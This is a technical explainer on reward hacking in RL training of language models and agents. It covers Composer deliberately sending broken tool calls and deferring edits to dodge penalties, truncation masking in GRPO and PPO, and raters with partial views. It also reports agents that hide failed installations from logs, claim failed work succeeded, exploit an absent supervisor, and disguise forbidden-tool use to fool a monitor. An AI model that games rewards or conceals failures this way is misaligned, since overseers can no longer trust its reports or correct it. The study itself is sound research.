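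Dropping attempts at random can pull a method's estimated value towards the baseline but never past it, so training that compares the method with the baseline still makes it more likely if it beats the baseline. The danger is much greater when the agent's own behaviour determines which attempts are dropped, because training can then discard its failures and keep its successes.

### Composer's broken tool calls

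*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a deployed model that learned to do this. The model, Composer, writes and edits code. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, trains Composer partly on users' reactions. It deploys a version of the model, collects billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from its interactions, converts users' responses into rewards and updates the model. It then tests the new version for regressions and deploys it. The cycle takes about five hours.

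Cursor trains on live data because users are much harder to simulate than computers. In a comparison on real traffic, this training increased the rate at which Composer 1.5's edits stayed in users' code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. It also exposed the model to every flaw in the pipeline that turned users' reactions into rewards.

Composer has to send a tool call, a request in a fixed format, to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer learned to send an invalid call deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because it would then never receive a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping these examples in the training data and counting them as negative.

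Composer found another way to avoid penalties for its code edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it learned to put off risky ones by asking the user clarifying questions, since it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Cursor does want the model to ask when a request is ambiguous. But because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the share of responses with edits would have fallen sharply if nobody had intervened. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and stabilised the editing rate by changing the reward function, though it does not say what it changed.

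The broken calls closely fit the dropped-attempt identity, but the connection is an inference because Cursor does not publish the baseline for its live training. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes simulated training in which the model attempts each problem several times and each attempt is compared with the group. A live request presumably produces only one attempt, so the baseline may have to average over requests of very different difficulty. The model would then gain from breaking calls on the hard ones. If the baseline was zero and failures earned negative rewards, the model would have gained from breaking a call whenever an honest attempt had a negative expected reward.

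The clarifying questions probably worked differently, since nothing in Cursor's account suggests that it dropped them from training. When an attempt is graded, the baseline doesn't change how it ranks against the alternatives. Suppose an accepted edit earns 1, a rejected edit earns −1 and a question earns 0. An edit with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of −0.2, so the question is better at any baseline. A fix would have to penalize needless questions or make an edit worth trying when the request is clear.

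Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking riskier but also harder to get away with, because real users object when the model fails to help, and each attempted hack becomes a kind of bug report. This argument is fair for errors that reach the reward, but weaker for broken tool calls, because the pipeline was discarding the examples that would have recorded the complaint. The rate of surviving edits has a similar weakness. It can rise if the model attempts only safe edits, so it needs to be read alongside the number of edits.

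### Responses that hit the length limit

Many more training runs lose attempts to a length limit. A language model that reasons before it answers may write tens of thousands of tokens, and engineers cap the length to save time and memory. A response that reaches the cap before giving an answer is a case of truncation rather than termination, and the automatic grader has no answer to check. The training system can penalise the response as a failure, drop it, or reduce the reward gradually as responses approach the cap. Researchers call dropping these responses "overlong filtering" or "masking".

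The best choice depends partly on what the cap is for. If users will face the same cap, a response that exceeds it has failed, and a score of 0 is accurate. If the cap exists only to make training cheaper, 0 is too low on average, because some of those responses would have reached the right answer with more room. Suppose 30% of them would have been correct and the baseline is 0.4. Their average score should then be 0.3, so a score of 0 is 0.3 too low. Dropping them has the same effect as scoring them at the baseline, which is 0.1 too high.

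#### Three ways to calculate the update

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a policy gradient method that needs no critic. For each problem, the model writes a group of responses, often 8 or 16. GRPO uses the group's average reward as a baseline, subtracts it from each response's reward, and usually divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

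Designers who mask truncated responses must choose whether to still count them towards the average. Suppose a group has ten responses: four are correct, two are wrong and four hit the cap. The three possibilities give the following weights in the update, without dividing by the standard deviation.

| Treatment of truncated responses | Baseline | Correct | Wrong | Truncated | Implied reward for truncation |
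|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score as 0 | 0.40 | +0.60 | −0.40 | −0.40 | 0 |
| Mask, but include in the average | 0.40 | +0.60 | −0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Mask and exclude from the average | 0.67 | +0.33 | −0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |

The six finished responses earn 0.67 on average. Finishing therefore looks 0.67 better than truncation when truncated responses score 0, and 0.27 better when they are masked but still included in the average. When they are also excluded from the average, finishing has no advantage.

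He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, tested all three on a model with 7 billion parameters and a cap of about 8,000 tokens. They start from a simple decomposition. If truncated responses score 0, then for each problem

expected reward = (probability of finishing) × (accuracy when finished),

so a model can improve by finishing more often or by answering better. In their main run, the cap initially cut off about 40% of responses. Over the first 100 steps, accuracy among finished responses dropped sharply, but overall accuracy rose because far fewer responses hit the cap. Only later did accuracy among finished responses begin to recover.

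Masking was meant to direct training towards better answers instead of shorter ones. When He and colleagues masked truncated responses and also excluded them from the average, accuracy among finished responses rose. But the share of truncated responses rose steadily and overall training accuracy fell, which they describe as "a form of reward hacking". Masking truncated responses but including them in the average gave results between those of full exclusion and no mask, as expected from the table.

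The masks also did not improve accuracy when the model had enough room to finish its responses. With a cap of about 32,000 tokens at test time, all three versions had the same accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Training without a mask also made responses much shorter. In the main run, the average length at the larger cap fell from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400 while accuracy stayed comparable, and responses grew longer again when later stages raised the training cap. For these reasons, He and colleagues used no mask in their final recipe.

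#### Conflicting results

Other teams have found masking useful. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and others, argues that penalising truncated responses can punish sound reasoning just for being long. Its basic GRPO run with a 32-billion-parameter model scored 30% on AIME 2024, and masking truncated responses raised this to 36%.

*DAPO* then added a soft penalty, which starts at 16,384 tokens and grows evenly until it reaches −1 at 20,480. If L is the length of the response, the penalty in that range is

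−(L − 16,384)/4,096.

A correct answer normally earns 1, but with the penalty it earns 0.5 at 18,432 tokens and 0 at the full 20,480. The penalty therefore starts before the cap, and a small overrun reduces the reward only slightly. When *DAPO* added this penalty, the score rose from 38% to 41%, after another change had raised it from 36% to 38%. The team added the changes one after another, so each gain shows how a change performed on top of the earlier ones and might differ in another order.

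Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* that the benefit of masking depended on the length cap. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model in stages with successively higher caps, and at each stage compared masking cut-off responses with penalizing them. Masking clearly helped at about 8,000 tokens, where the cap cut off around 30% of responses at first. It helped less at 16,000, made almost no difference at 24,000 and did harm at 32,000. In that last stage, the model trained with a penalty scored 71.4% on AIME 2024 and 48.0% on a set of programming problems, compared with 70.2% and 45.1% for the model trained with masking.

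The mathematics gap is small compared with the noise, since Liu and colleagues report a standard deviation of about 0.7 points for a single AIME 2024 score. The programming gap is larger, and it persisted when they let both models write up to 64,000 tokens at test time, which is evidence against the idea that a length penalty trains a model to stop too early.

The pattern may arise because the cap affects which kinds of responses are truncated. At 8,000 tokens, many may be sound solutions that needed more space, so the baseline is a better estimate of their worth than 0. At 32,000, a larger share may be hopeless, so 0 is a closer estimate. This would not explain why He and colleagues found no benefit at 8,000 tokens. However, the two teams started from different models, and Liu and colleagues describe masking as assigning no reward to the whole sample, which could mean either of the masks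 in the table.

Results with agents are also mixed. *ScienceIDE* (2026), which trains agents on scientific software, compared runs with and without a truncation mask, and the run without one collapsed. Cursor saw no benefit from masking in small-scale tests of Composer 2 and decided against it, citing earlier work in which masking made responses grow too quickly. Composer 2 can summarise its own work and continue from the summary, so it seldom reaches the cap.

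Penalising truncation also has drawbacks. *DLER* (2025), which treats a cap as the simplest way to make a model concise, measured how much a tighter cap destabilises the training signal. Across 512 problems with 16 responses each, the variance of the update weights was 0.29 with a cap of 16,000 tokens and 0.40 with a cap of 4,000. To reduce the resulting bias, it recommends scaling the weights over the whole batch instead of within each small group. If few responses hit the cap at first, truncation may decline on its own. In *PAEC* (2026), a cap of 3,072 tokens initially cut off about a tenth of responses. Unfinished answers earned no reward, and the share quickly fell and stayed low.

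#### Masking only some truncated responses

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, tried a compromise for models that write code. Their system masks a response, with probability ρ, only if it reaches the length cap, is not known to be wrong and does not appear to be repeating itself. To check for repetition, the system compares the last 128 tokens with the 128 before them. Truncated responses still count towards the group average.

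Under the dropped-attempt identity, an eligible response with a normal score of 0 has an implied reward of ρ times the baseline. If ρ is 0.3 and the baseline is 0.4, this reward is 0.12, so an unfinished response is penalized less than it would be with a reward of 0 but still receives much less than a correct one. The repetition check excludes many responses that would be worthless at any length.

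Li and colleagues found that masking every truncated response made performance rise quickly and then fall. Masking fewer slowed the initial improvement but led to a higher peak. Conditional masking was more stable than full masking or no masking. But masking 30% of eligible responses made outputs grow about as fast as masking them all, so a small implied reward for truncation was enough to lengthen responses considerably.

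### Reward conditional on finishing

*EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) works out what happens when a system with a critic drops truncated responses from training. The paper uses PPO, the algorithm that Pardo and colleagues tested on simulated robots, and calls the policy the actor. Engineers can filter truncated responses out of the actor's training, the critic's training or both.

Take one problem and treat each whole response as a single action. Let P be the probability that a response finishes, and let m be the average reward among finished responses. A critic that trains only on finished responses learns to predict m instead of the average over all responses. If the actor also trains only on finished responses, its average update is

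the average over finished responses of (R − m) × ∇log π(τ).

This turns out to be the gradient of m itself. To see why, let N be the sum of π(τ)R(τ) over all finished responses, so that m = N/P. The quotient rule gives

∇m = (∇N − m∇P)/P.

Both N and P are sums over finished responses, and the gradient of π(τ) is π(τ)∇log π(τ). Substituting this gives

∇m = Σ (π(τ)/P) × (R(τ) − m) × ∇log π(τ),

where the sum runs over finished responses. Since π(τ)/P is the probability of a response given that it finished, the right-hand side is the actor's average update.

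When ungraded attempts are filtered out for both networks, the model learns to score well on the responses it finishes, but it isn't directly trained to finish more of them. A model that finishes 90% of its responses and gets 60% of those right solves 54% of problems. This training objective ranks it below a model that finishes 20% and gets 80% of those right, even though the second model solves only 16% of problems.

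The derivation is a special case of the dropped-attempt identity, with the baseline equal to m. Each truncated response counts as if it had earned the average reward of a finished one. This implied reward for truncation rises with accuracy among finished responses, which removes the pressure to finish even when almost every response is truncated.

The proof assumes an accurate critic and leaves out some safeguards that real systems use to keep updates small. It also treats the response as a single choice, although the model chooses one token at a time. Zhou and colleagues note that the critic is still biased towards finished responses at the token level, but the exact equality need not hold.

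#### Truncation approaching 100%

Zhou and colleagues tested the prediction with Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter language model, on 200 programming problems that award partial credit. Each training step used 512 responses of at most 32,768 tokens, 32 for each of 16 problems. The critic trained alone for 30 steps before the actor started training. The researchers compared three runs. One filtered truncated responses out of the training data for both networks, another filtered them for the actor only, and the third kept them for both.

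When truncated responses were filtered out of the training of both networks, the average reward among finished responses rose, but the share of truncated responses approached 100%. The average reward over all responses therefore stayed low, although a chart of finished responses alone would have made the run look successful. Restoring the truncated responses to both networks was not a reliable solution, because reward collapsed repeatedly in the run without any filtering.

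A second experiment used mathematics problems with a cap of 8,192 tokens. Filtering the training data for both networks again led to more truncation and lower overall performance. This agrees with what He and colleagues saw when they excluded truncated responses from the group average, although their method had no critic. In both cases, the baseline covered only finished responses.

#### Filtering only the actor

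Zhou and colleagues recommend hiding truncated responses from the actor but not from the critic. The critic then learns V, the average reward over all responses, and the actor's average update becomes

∇m + (m − V) × ∇log P.

The new term encourages the model to finish whenever finished responses earn more than the overall average. Let P be the share of responses that finish, m their average reward, and V the average reward over all responses. If truncated responses earn 0, V equals P × m, so m − V is m(1 − P), and for a given m the encouragement grows as finishing becomes rarer. When a model finishes 60% of its responses and two thirds of those are correct, V is 0.4 and m − V is about 0.27. When it finishes 10% and 80% of those are correct, V is only 0.08 and m − V is 0.72, so truncation looks much worse than finishing. If the critic had been trained only on finished responses, the implied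 reward for truncation in the second case would have been 0.8.

Some bias remains because a truncated response now earns V instead of its actual score. If V is 0.4 and an approach has a 30% chance of producing a correct answer within the cap, the actor does better by running over the cap than by finishing. If truncation were scored as 0, finishing would be better. Zhou and colleagues prove that the average update with filtering differs from the unfiltered one by at most 2Γ times the share of truncated responses, where Γ is the largest contribution a single response can make. The bias therefore shrinks to zero as the truncated share does, but the bound allows a large bias when many responses hit the cap.

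Actor-only filtering was also unstable. It did best of the three in the programming experiment, with higher reward and less truncation overall, but truncation spiked and reward fell near step 160. In the mathematics experiment, it performed about as well as the unfiltered run for a while and then collapsed. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the programming runs from three different starting points for the critic, two of the three collapsed.

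The EasyPPO paper traces much of this instability to noise in the critic's training data. Responses to one problem may all earn similar rewards, while responses to another vary widely. Once the critic's predictions are accurate, this variation accounts for most of the size of its individual updates. For the same critic features, a problem whose rewards have a standard deviation of 0.3 then contributes 36 times as much to the average squared update as one with a standard deviation of 0.05. EasyPPO therefore divides each problem's critic loss by the standard deviation of its rewards. It also trains the critic on smaller batches, which limits the effect of extreme responses when the system caps the size of each update.

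None of the three repeated EasyPPO runs collapsed. EasyPPO's best score on the programming test was 14.8 out of 100, against 13.9 for actor-only filtering and 12.9 for ordinary PPO without filtering. On AIME 2024, the best scores were 65.5 for EasyPPO, 60.7 for actor-only filtering and 64.1 for ordinary PPO, so actor-only filtering did worse than no filtering. These comparisons used one run per method and task, and the differences are modest, so the evidence for greater stability is stronger than the evidence for a large gain in ability.

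### Drift and deliberate evasion

Longer reasoning often produces better answers, so training on finished responses can reward length until more and more responses run over the length cap. If those responses are excluded from both the update and the baseline, nothing pushes the length back down. Rising truncation therefore does not show that a model is trying to avoid a grade, because it can happen without the model recognising a hopeless problem or representing the rule that removes truncated responses from training.

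Composer's broken calls look more selective, because Cursor says they occurred on tasks the model was likely to fail. Cursor also describes them as deliberate, but its account includes no failure rates by task difficulty and no examples of the model's reasoning. Policy gradient training could produce the same pattern without the model planning it. If training keeps making honest attempts at hard tasks less likely, broken calls will become more common on those tasks, even if the model has no concept of a discarded example.

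To distinguish drift from evasion, engineers could compare two kinds of task that normally need about the same number of tokens, since hard problems often hit the cap simply because they take longer to solve. If the model runs over the cap much more often on the kind it usually fails, drift in length is a poor explanation. For broken tool calls, they could compare tasks that need the same tools. A model that merely struggles with the format should make similar errors on easy and hard tasks, whereas one that has learned to avoid grades should make more errors on tasks where an honest attempt would probably fail.

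## Raters who see only part of what the agent did

Sometimes a rater grades an attempt after seeing only part of it. For example, a person rating a coding agent may read its final message without checking which files it changed. Every attempt in the training data then has a reward, so methods that correct for missing rewards can't fix the error, which is in the reward itself.

### Goals that leave something out

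In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied a machine that optimises a goal covering only some of the things a person values. In their model, the state of the world has L attributes, and the person's utility rises with each of them. The machine's proxy goal covers only J of these attributes, where J is less than L. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another.

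If the machine settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the machine could lower one of them further, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, so utility is the sum of the four levels. No level can fall below 0, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two start at 7, which gives a utility of 16. If the proxy is revenue plus engagement, the machine may raise utility at first, up to the maximum of 20 when all four levels are 5. But the proxy keeps rising until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are 0. Utility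 is then about 14.1, lower than at the start.

The loss is limited here because diversity and well-being can't fall below 0. The paper's main theorem gives the condition under which losses have no limit. For every level of utility, the states that are both possible and at least that good must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must make the world either impossible or undesirable. Optimising any incomplete proxy then eventually pushes utility below any given level, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Without the condition, this guarantee fails for at least some proxies.

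This conclusion is stronger than the hackability theorem of Skalse and colleagues, which shows only that some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true return. The conclusion also requires stronger assumptions, mainly that the machine keeps optimising without limit and that everything of value competes for the same resources.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that some remedies work if utility has diminishing returns and higher attribute levels don't take fewer resources. The simplest is to stop the machine from changing any omitted attribute. Every gain on a suitable proxy is then a gain in utility, but the rule is hard to enforce for attributes that nobody has listed.

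Alternatively, the person can update the proxy at regular intervals. This fails against an arbitrary machine, which might destroy something valuable for a tiny gain before the person can react. It works if the machine is efficient, meaning that it lowers omitted attributes only as far as it must to raise the proxy. The person should then choose the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the extra utility per unit of resources. On the website, an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s), so the starting sensitivity is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being. Revenue and engagement are therefore the right proxy to begin with, even though it ends in harm if left in place, and the person has to replace it or stop the machine once the levels are equal. Combining the two remedies gives the strongest guarantee. Utility converges to its maximum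 if each new proxy contains only the most and least sensitive attributes and the machine leaves the rest alone.

Updating the proxy requires someone who can see every attribute. A person who can't observe community well-being, for example, can't tell when to change the proxy.

### How hidden events look to a rater

A rater who can't see part of an attempt has to guess what happened. In the repair example, suppose a rater sees that a job is finished but not whether the machine failed later. If the rater believes that a fraction q of quick fixes fail, they value a quick fix at 1 − 4q and a careful one at 0.6, so they prefer the quick fix when q is below 10%. The true failure rate is 30%, so this threshold is equivalent to charging one third of the failure costs.

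Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed such guesses in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chatbots. In RLHF, people compare pairs of attempts, an algorithm infers a return function from their choices, and training looks for the policy that maximises it. The hidden events in their analysis are part of the attempt itself. (*RLHS* (2025) treats ratings given before an attempt's consequences occur as a separate problem.)

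The usual model assumes that raters see everything and prefer attempt s to attempt s′ with probability

σ(β(G(s) − G(s′))),

where G is the true return, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and β measures how consistently the rater picks the better attempt. With enough comparisons, the algorithm can calculate the difference in return between any two attempts. That determines G up to an added constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best.

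Now suppose that the rater sees only an observation O(s), such as a log file. Let B(s′ | o) be the probability that the rater gives to the history s′ after observing o. The attempt's apparent return is the average under that belief,

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′),

where the sum runs over all possible histories. The rater chooses according to G_obs, and an algorithm that assumes the rater saw everything infers G_obs instead of G. Training then maximises the policy's average apparent return, J_obs, instead of its average true return, J. Direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same problem.

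### Hiding a failed installation

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an agent sets up a computer. After installing a graphics driver, it can stop there or try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs run on the graphics card. If it tries, it can log any error or use a setting that keeps errors out of the log. The agent gets a reward of 1 for the driver. A successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. Hiding a failure subtracts a further r.

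The rater reads only the log. If only the driver appears in the log, the agent may have stopped there or hidden a failure. Let h be the probability that the rater assigns to a hidden failure.

A logged failure has a return of 1 − 5 = −4. A hidden one appears to be worth 1 − h(5 + r), so hiding it pays whenever

h < 5/(5 + r).

With r at 1, the rater has to be more than 83% sure that a silent log conceals a failure before hiding stops increasing the agent's return. If the rater doesn't mind hidden errors more than visible ones, r is 0, and any doubt that the log conceals a failure makes hiding the better option. The following table gives the returns with r at 1.

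| Chance that CUDA installs | Policy | True return | Apparent return, h = 0.5 | Apparent return, h = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Stop after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |
| 50% | Try, and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | Try, and hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 10% | Stop after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |
| 10% | Try, and log errors | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 10% | Try, and hide errors | −3.4 | −0.7 | −2.9 |

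When the installation has a 50% chance of success, the best policy is to try it and log any error. The agent learns this policy if the rater is very suspicious, but learns to hide errors if h is 0.5.

When the chance is only 10%, the agent should stop after the driver, but a suspicious rater marks down stopping too, because it leaves the same silent log as a hidden failure. With h at 0.9, the agent does best by making an attempt that will probably fail and logging the error, which shows that it hid nothing. No level of suspicion leads to the right policy, because hiding errors always looks better to the rater than stopping. Both produce the same log if the installation fails, and hiding produces a better one if it succeeds.

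### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues give names to the two failures in the table. For each history, the overestimation error is the amount by which the apparent return exceeds the true return, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short, or zero. Averaging over the histories that a policy produces gives Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π). Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows

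- deceptive inflation if it has a higher Ē⁺ and a higher apparent return
- overjustification if it has a lower Ē⁻ and a lower true return.

With a 50% chance of success and h at 0.5, hiding errors is deceptive inflation. The rater overestimates that policy by 1.5 on average and judges the honest one correctly. With a 10% chance and h at 0.9, trying the installation and logging the error is overjustification. If the agent had stopped instead, the rater would have underestimated it by 5.4, and the agent gives up 3.5 in true return to avoid that misunderstanding. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting on the details of last week's work, so that the adviser is better informed but there is no time to plan what to do next.

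Let π* be a policy that is optimal but doesn't look optimal to the rater, and let π_obs be one that looks optimal but isn't. They prove that π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π*.

The proof starts from a single history. At most one of its two errors is above zero, so the apparent return minus the true return equals the overestimation error minus the underestimation error. Averaging over a policy's histories gives

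J_obs(π) − J(π) = Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π).

By assumption, π_obs has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than π*, so the left-hand side is larger for π_obs. The right-hand side must then be larger too, so π_obs must have a higher Ē⁺ or a lower Ē⁻ than π*. A higher Ē⁺ together with the higher apparent return is deceptive inflation, and a lower Ē⁻ together with the lower true return is overjustification.

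By the same subtraction, the rater must overestimate the return of π_obs by at least as much as π_obs loses in true return. For example, hiding errors when the chance of success is 50% loses 0.5 in true return, and the rater's estimate is 1.5 too high.

#### What the theorem assumes

Lang and colleagues show that RLHF maximises the apparent return if observations are deterministic, so that a given history always produces the same log, and if raters choose according to expected returns under their beliefs. Real people don't reliably choose this way, and Lang and colleagues expect the practical problems to be at least as bad.

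The rater's belief also has to stay the same whatever the policy. If raters knew the policy and how the environment works, and updated their beliefs by Bayes' rule, every policy's average apparent return would equal its true return. A rater who knew that the agent always tries to install CUDA and always hides errors would read every silent log as a failure and correctly value that policy at 3.0. A rater who knew that the agent always stops would read the same log as harmless and value that policy at 1.0. In practice, raters are unlikely to know the policy this well, because they see individual attempts and the policy changes throughout training.

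"Deceptive" here describes the effect on the rater's estimates, not the agent's intent. Overestimation also doesn't prove that a policy is bad, since Lang and colleagues construct cases in which the rater overrates the best action.

Telling raters to score differently does not always help. Suppose an agent can choose A, B or C. C is the best option, but it occasionally leads to A's outcome, and its usual outcome looks identical to B's. The rater must then give B's outcome and C's usual outcome the same score. If that score is higher than A's, the agent learns to choose B, which always earns it. If it is lower, the agent learns to choose A. The agent could learn to choose C only if the scores were tied.

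### Correcting for what the rater could see

If designers know what raters saw and believed, they can attribute each rating to the events the rater had in mind. They fit a return function whose average over what the rater believed may have happened reproduces the rater's choices. During training, they apply this function to what the agent actually did.

Lang and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has installed the programming language Python and can add NumPy, a library for numerical work. Installing NumPy adds 5 to the reward, and a failed attempt subtracts 1. By default, the software logs only errors, so a successful installation leaves nothing in the log. A verbose setting also logs successes, but this adds clutter the user dislikes, which subtracts 1. If the installation has a 50% chance of success, attempting it raises the average reward by 2 with the default setting and by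 1.5 with the verbose one, compared with stopping.

Let t be the rater's trust, the probability that a silent log means NumPy is installed. Stopping appears to gain 5t, because it always leaves a silent log, while the default setting appears to gain only 2.5t − 0.5, because half the time it leaves an error in the log. Ordinary RLHF therefore never trains the agent to use the default setting. It trains the agent to stop if t is above 0.3 and to use the verbose setting if t is lower.

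The correction solves this problem. The algorithm can use the other logs to learn the value of stopping and of every other step except a silent success. If t is 0.9, the rater values a silent log at 4.5 more than stopping, so the algorithm can calculate that NumPy is worth 4.5/0.9 = 5.

#### Ambiguity with unlimited data

The CUDA example has a flaw that no amount of feedback can fix. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent turned off error messages. Suppose the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely. A success is truly worth 10 in both, but the ratings would be the same if it were worth 30 with error messages off and −10 with them on, because the average is still 10. With a 50% chance of success, an algorithm that settled on those values would calculate a return of 13 for hiding errors and −6.5 for logging them.

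In general, let B be a matrix with a row for each observation and a column for each history, where each entry is the probability the rater assigns to that history after seeing that observation. Adding a function D to the return function leaves all the rater's choices unchanged if BD = 0, meaning that D averages to zero under every belief the rater might hold. Lang and colleagues define the ambiguity as the set of all such functions that some assignment of rewards to states could produce. They prove that unlimited comparisons leave exactly this set undetermined, apart from an added constant. In the NumPy example, the ambiguity contains only zero. Elsewhere it can be large, and they give a case in which some return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse policies than ordinary RLHF would. They suggest, as one option, that the algorithm act conservatively given this uncertainty.

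#### Errors in the assumed beliefs

Designers can at best estimate what raters believe. If there is no ambiguity, and the assumed belief matrix differs from the real one by a sufficiently small amount ρ, Lang and colleagues prove that the error in the inferred return function is at most

ρ × ‖G‖ × Q,

where ‖G‖ is the size of the true return function and Q depends on how well the rater's beliefs distinguish one return function from another. This also limits how much true return the resulting policy can lose.

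Q can be large. If the rater's trust in a silent log is 0.9 and the designers assume 0.8, they infer that NumPy is worth 5.6 instead of 5. If the rater's trust is 0.01 and they assume 0.02, they infer 2.5. Their belief is off by only 0.01 in the second case, compared with 0.1 in the first, but their estimate is worse because a rater who almost never trusts a silent log reveals little about what a silent success is worth.

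#### A test with a simulated rater

Lang and colleagues tested the correction on two versions of each example. Ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy in all four cases, while the corrected algorithm found the best policy in three. It failed on the CUDA example with a 50% chance of success and h at 0.5, where it still learned to hide errors. With a 10% chance and h at 0.9, it correctly learned to stop, but the ambiguity was also present in that case, and Lang and colleagues attributed the result to luck. The theory can therefore explain only the two NumPy successes. The rater was also simulated and followed the assumed model exactly, and the algorithm had access to the rater's beliefs.

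### Modelling beliefs about features

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume that people think in terms of features, such as whether a robot grasped a ball, since real raters don't assign probabilities to every possible history of a computer. The true return is the sum of the features present, each multiplied by its value to the rater. The rating is the same weighted sum, but over the features the rater believes are present.

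In a 2017 experiment, raters watched videos of a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought it was holding a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. Ordinary training attributes their approval to the hand's actual position. If the algorithm modeled what the raters believed, it could instead attribute the approval to grasping and learn that the raters want the ball grasped.

For example, suppose a rater of repairs values a finished job at a and a later failure at b. The rater expects 10% of jobs with a test report to fail and 40% of jobs without one, and gives them ratings of 0.6 and −0.6. An algorithm that knows these beliefs can solve

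a + 0.1b = 0.6 and a + 0.4b = −0.6,

which gives a = 1 and b = −4. It can then score each repair by whether it really failed. If the rater expected 30% of jobs to fail with or without a report, both ratings would be −0.2, and the algorithm could not separate a from b. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if the rater's beliefs vary enough to determine the return of every possible history.

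They also prove that designers can replace the rater's exact list of features with a larger set if that set can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true model allows, and if the larger model is itself complete. They suggest building such a set from the internal representations of large AI models, but the paper is theoretical and doesn't test this.

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) proposes "belief misalignment" as a measure of deception in conversations. This measure agreed with human judgements better than the alternatives did, and training language models with it as a reward substantially reduced deception.

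### Evidence from language models

Human raters can also have an incomplete view of work they can see in full, if they lack the time or skill to check it. Lang and Forré cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which language models trained with RLHF misled such raters into overestimating the models' performance on question-answering and programming tasks.

Current agents also conceal failures much as the agent in the CUDA example does. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested nine models on 477 tasks that put them under some form of pressure, such as an instruction from an authority or a corrupted file, and compared each task with a version without pressure. Some agents claimed to have completed work that had failed, and others left known limitations out of their reports. How often this happened varied widely between models. The benchmark tests models only after training, so it can't show whether raters'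 limited views caused the behaviour, which would require comparing models before and after training.

#### An absent supervisor

Çağatan and Zhao (2026) made such a comparison in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, using the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid-based games from 2017. They converted nine of the games to text so that language models could play them. In five of the nine, the reward the agent observes differs from a hidden score that measures what the designers wanted.

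Absent Supervisor is the only game that varies whether a supervisor is present. The shortest path to the goal crosses a penalised tile, but the observed reward includes the penalty only when the supervisor is there, as if it came from a rater who never suspects unseen misbehaviour. The hidden score is meant to reflect safe behaviour in both cases.

Four large models with no training on the game took the short path whether or not the supervisor was present. GPT-5-mini, for example, averaged 28.1 on the observed reward and 13.4 on the hidden score. These results are weak evidence that the models were exploiting the supervisor's absence, because they did the same when supervised and their instructions didn't mention the rewards.

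Training gave clearer results. Çağatan and Zhao used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the observed reward. Before training, all the models scored near the bottom on both the observed reward and the hidden score, with no comparable gap between the two. In the two smallest models, the observed reward then rose sharply while the hidden score stayed near zero. Two of the three runs of the 7-billion-parameter model reached about 25 on the observed reward and 10 on the hidden score. The 14-billion-parameter model, whose training stopped before it had fully converged, reached about 40 and 25, so the gap was again about 15.

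Çağatan and Zhao attribute the gap to poor exploration, since the models settled on the short path before finding the safe one. Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed this but didn't prevent it. But better exploration alone would probably not close the gap, because the short path earns more observed reward than the safe one when the supervisor is absent. An agent that had tried both would still have reason to take the short path.

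#### Forbidden tools and full records

In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on final outcomes alone. In one task, the models answered questions by searching for information, but also had access to a forbidden tool that gave the correct answers. Before training, all three models used the tool on less than 1% of questions. Afterwards they used it on more than 99%, and on 5% to 15% of questions they presented the tool's output as the result of an ordinary web search.

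Training did not increase deception in every task. In a role-playing task, where agents could admit or conceal a mistake or a hidden motive, deception rates changed little for two of the models and fell from 69% to 31% for the third. Cheating was also unusually easy in the search task, because the researchers gave the agents a tool that let them skip the work.

Li and colleagues then tried to correct agents that had already learned to cheat. A penalty from a fixed monitor reduced forbidden tool use at first, but tool use rose again as the agents found wording the monitor accepted. The two smallest models ended up using the tool on nearly every question, and the largest used it on 37%.

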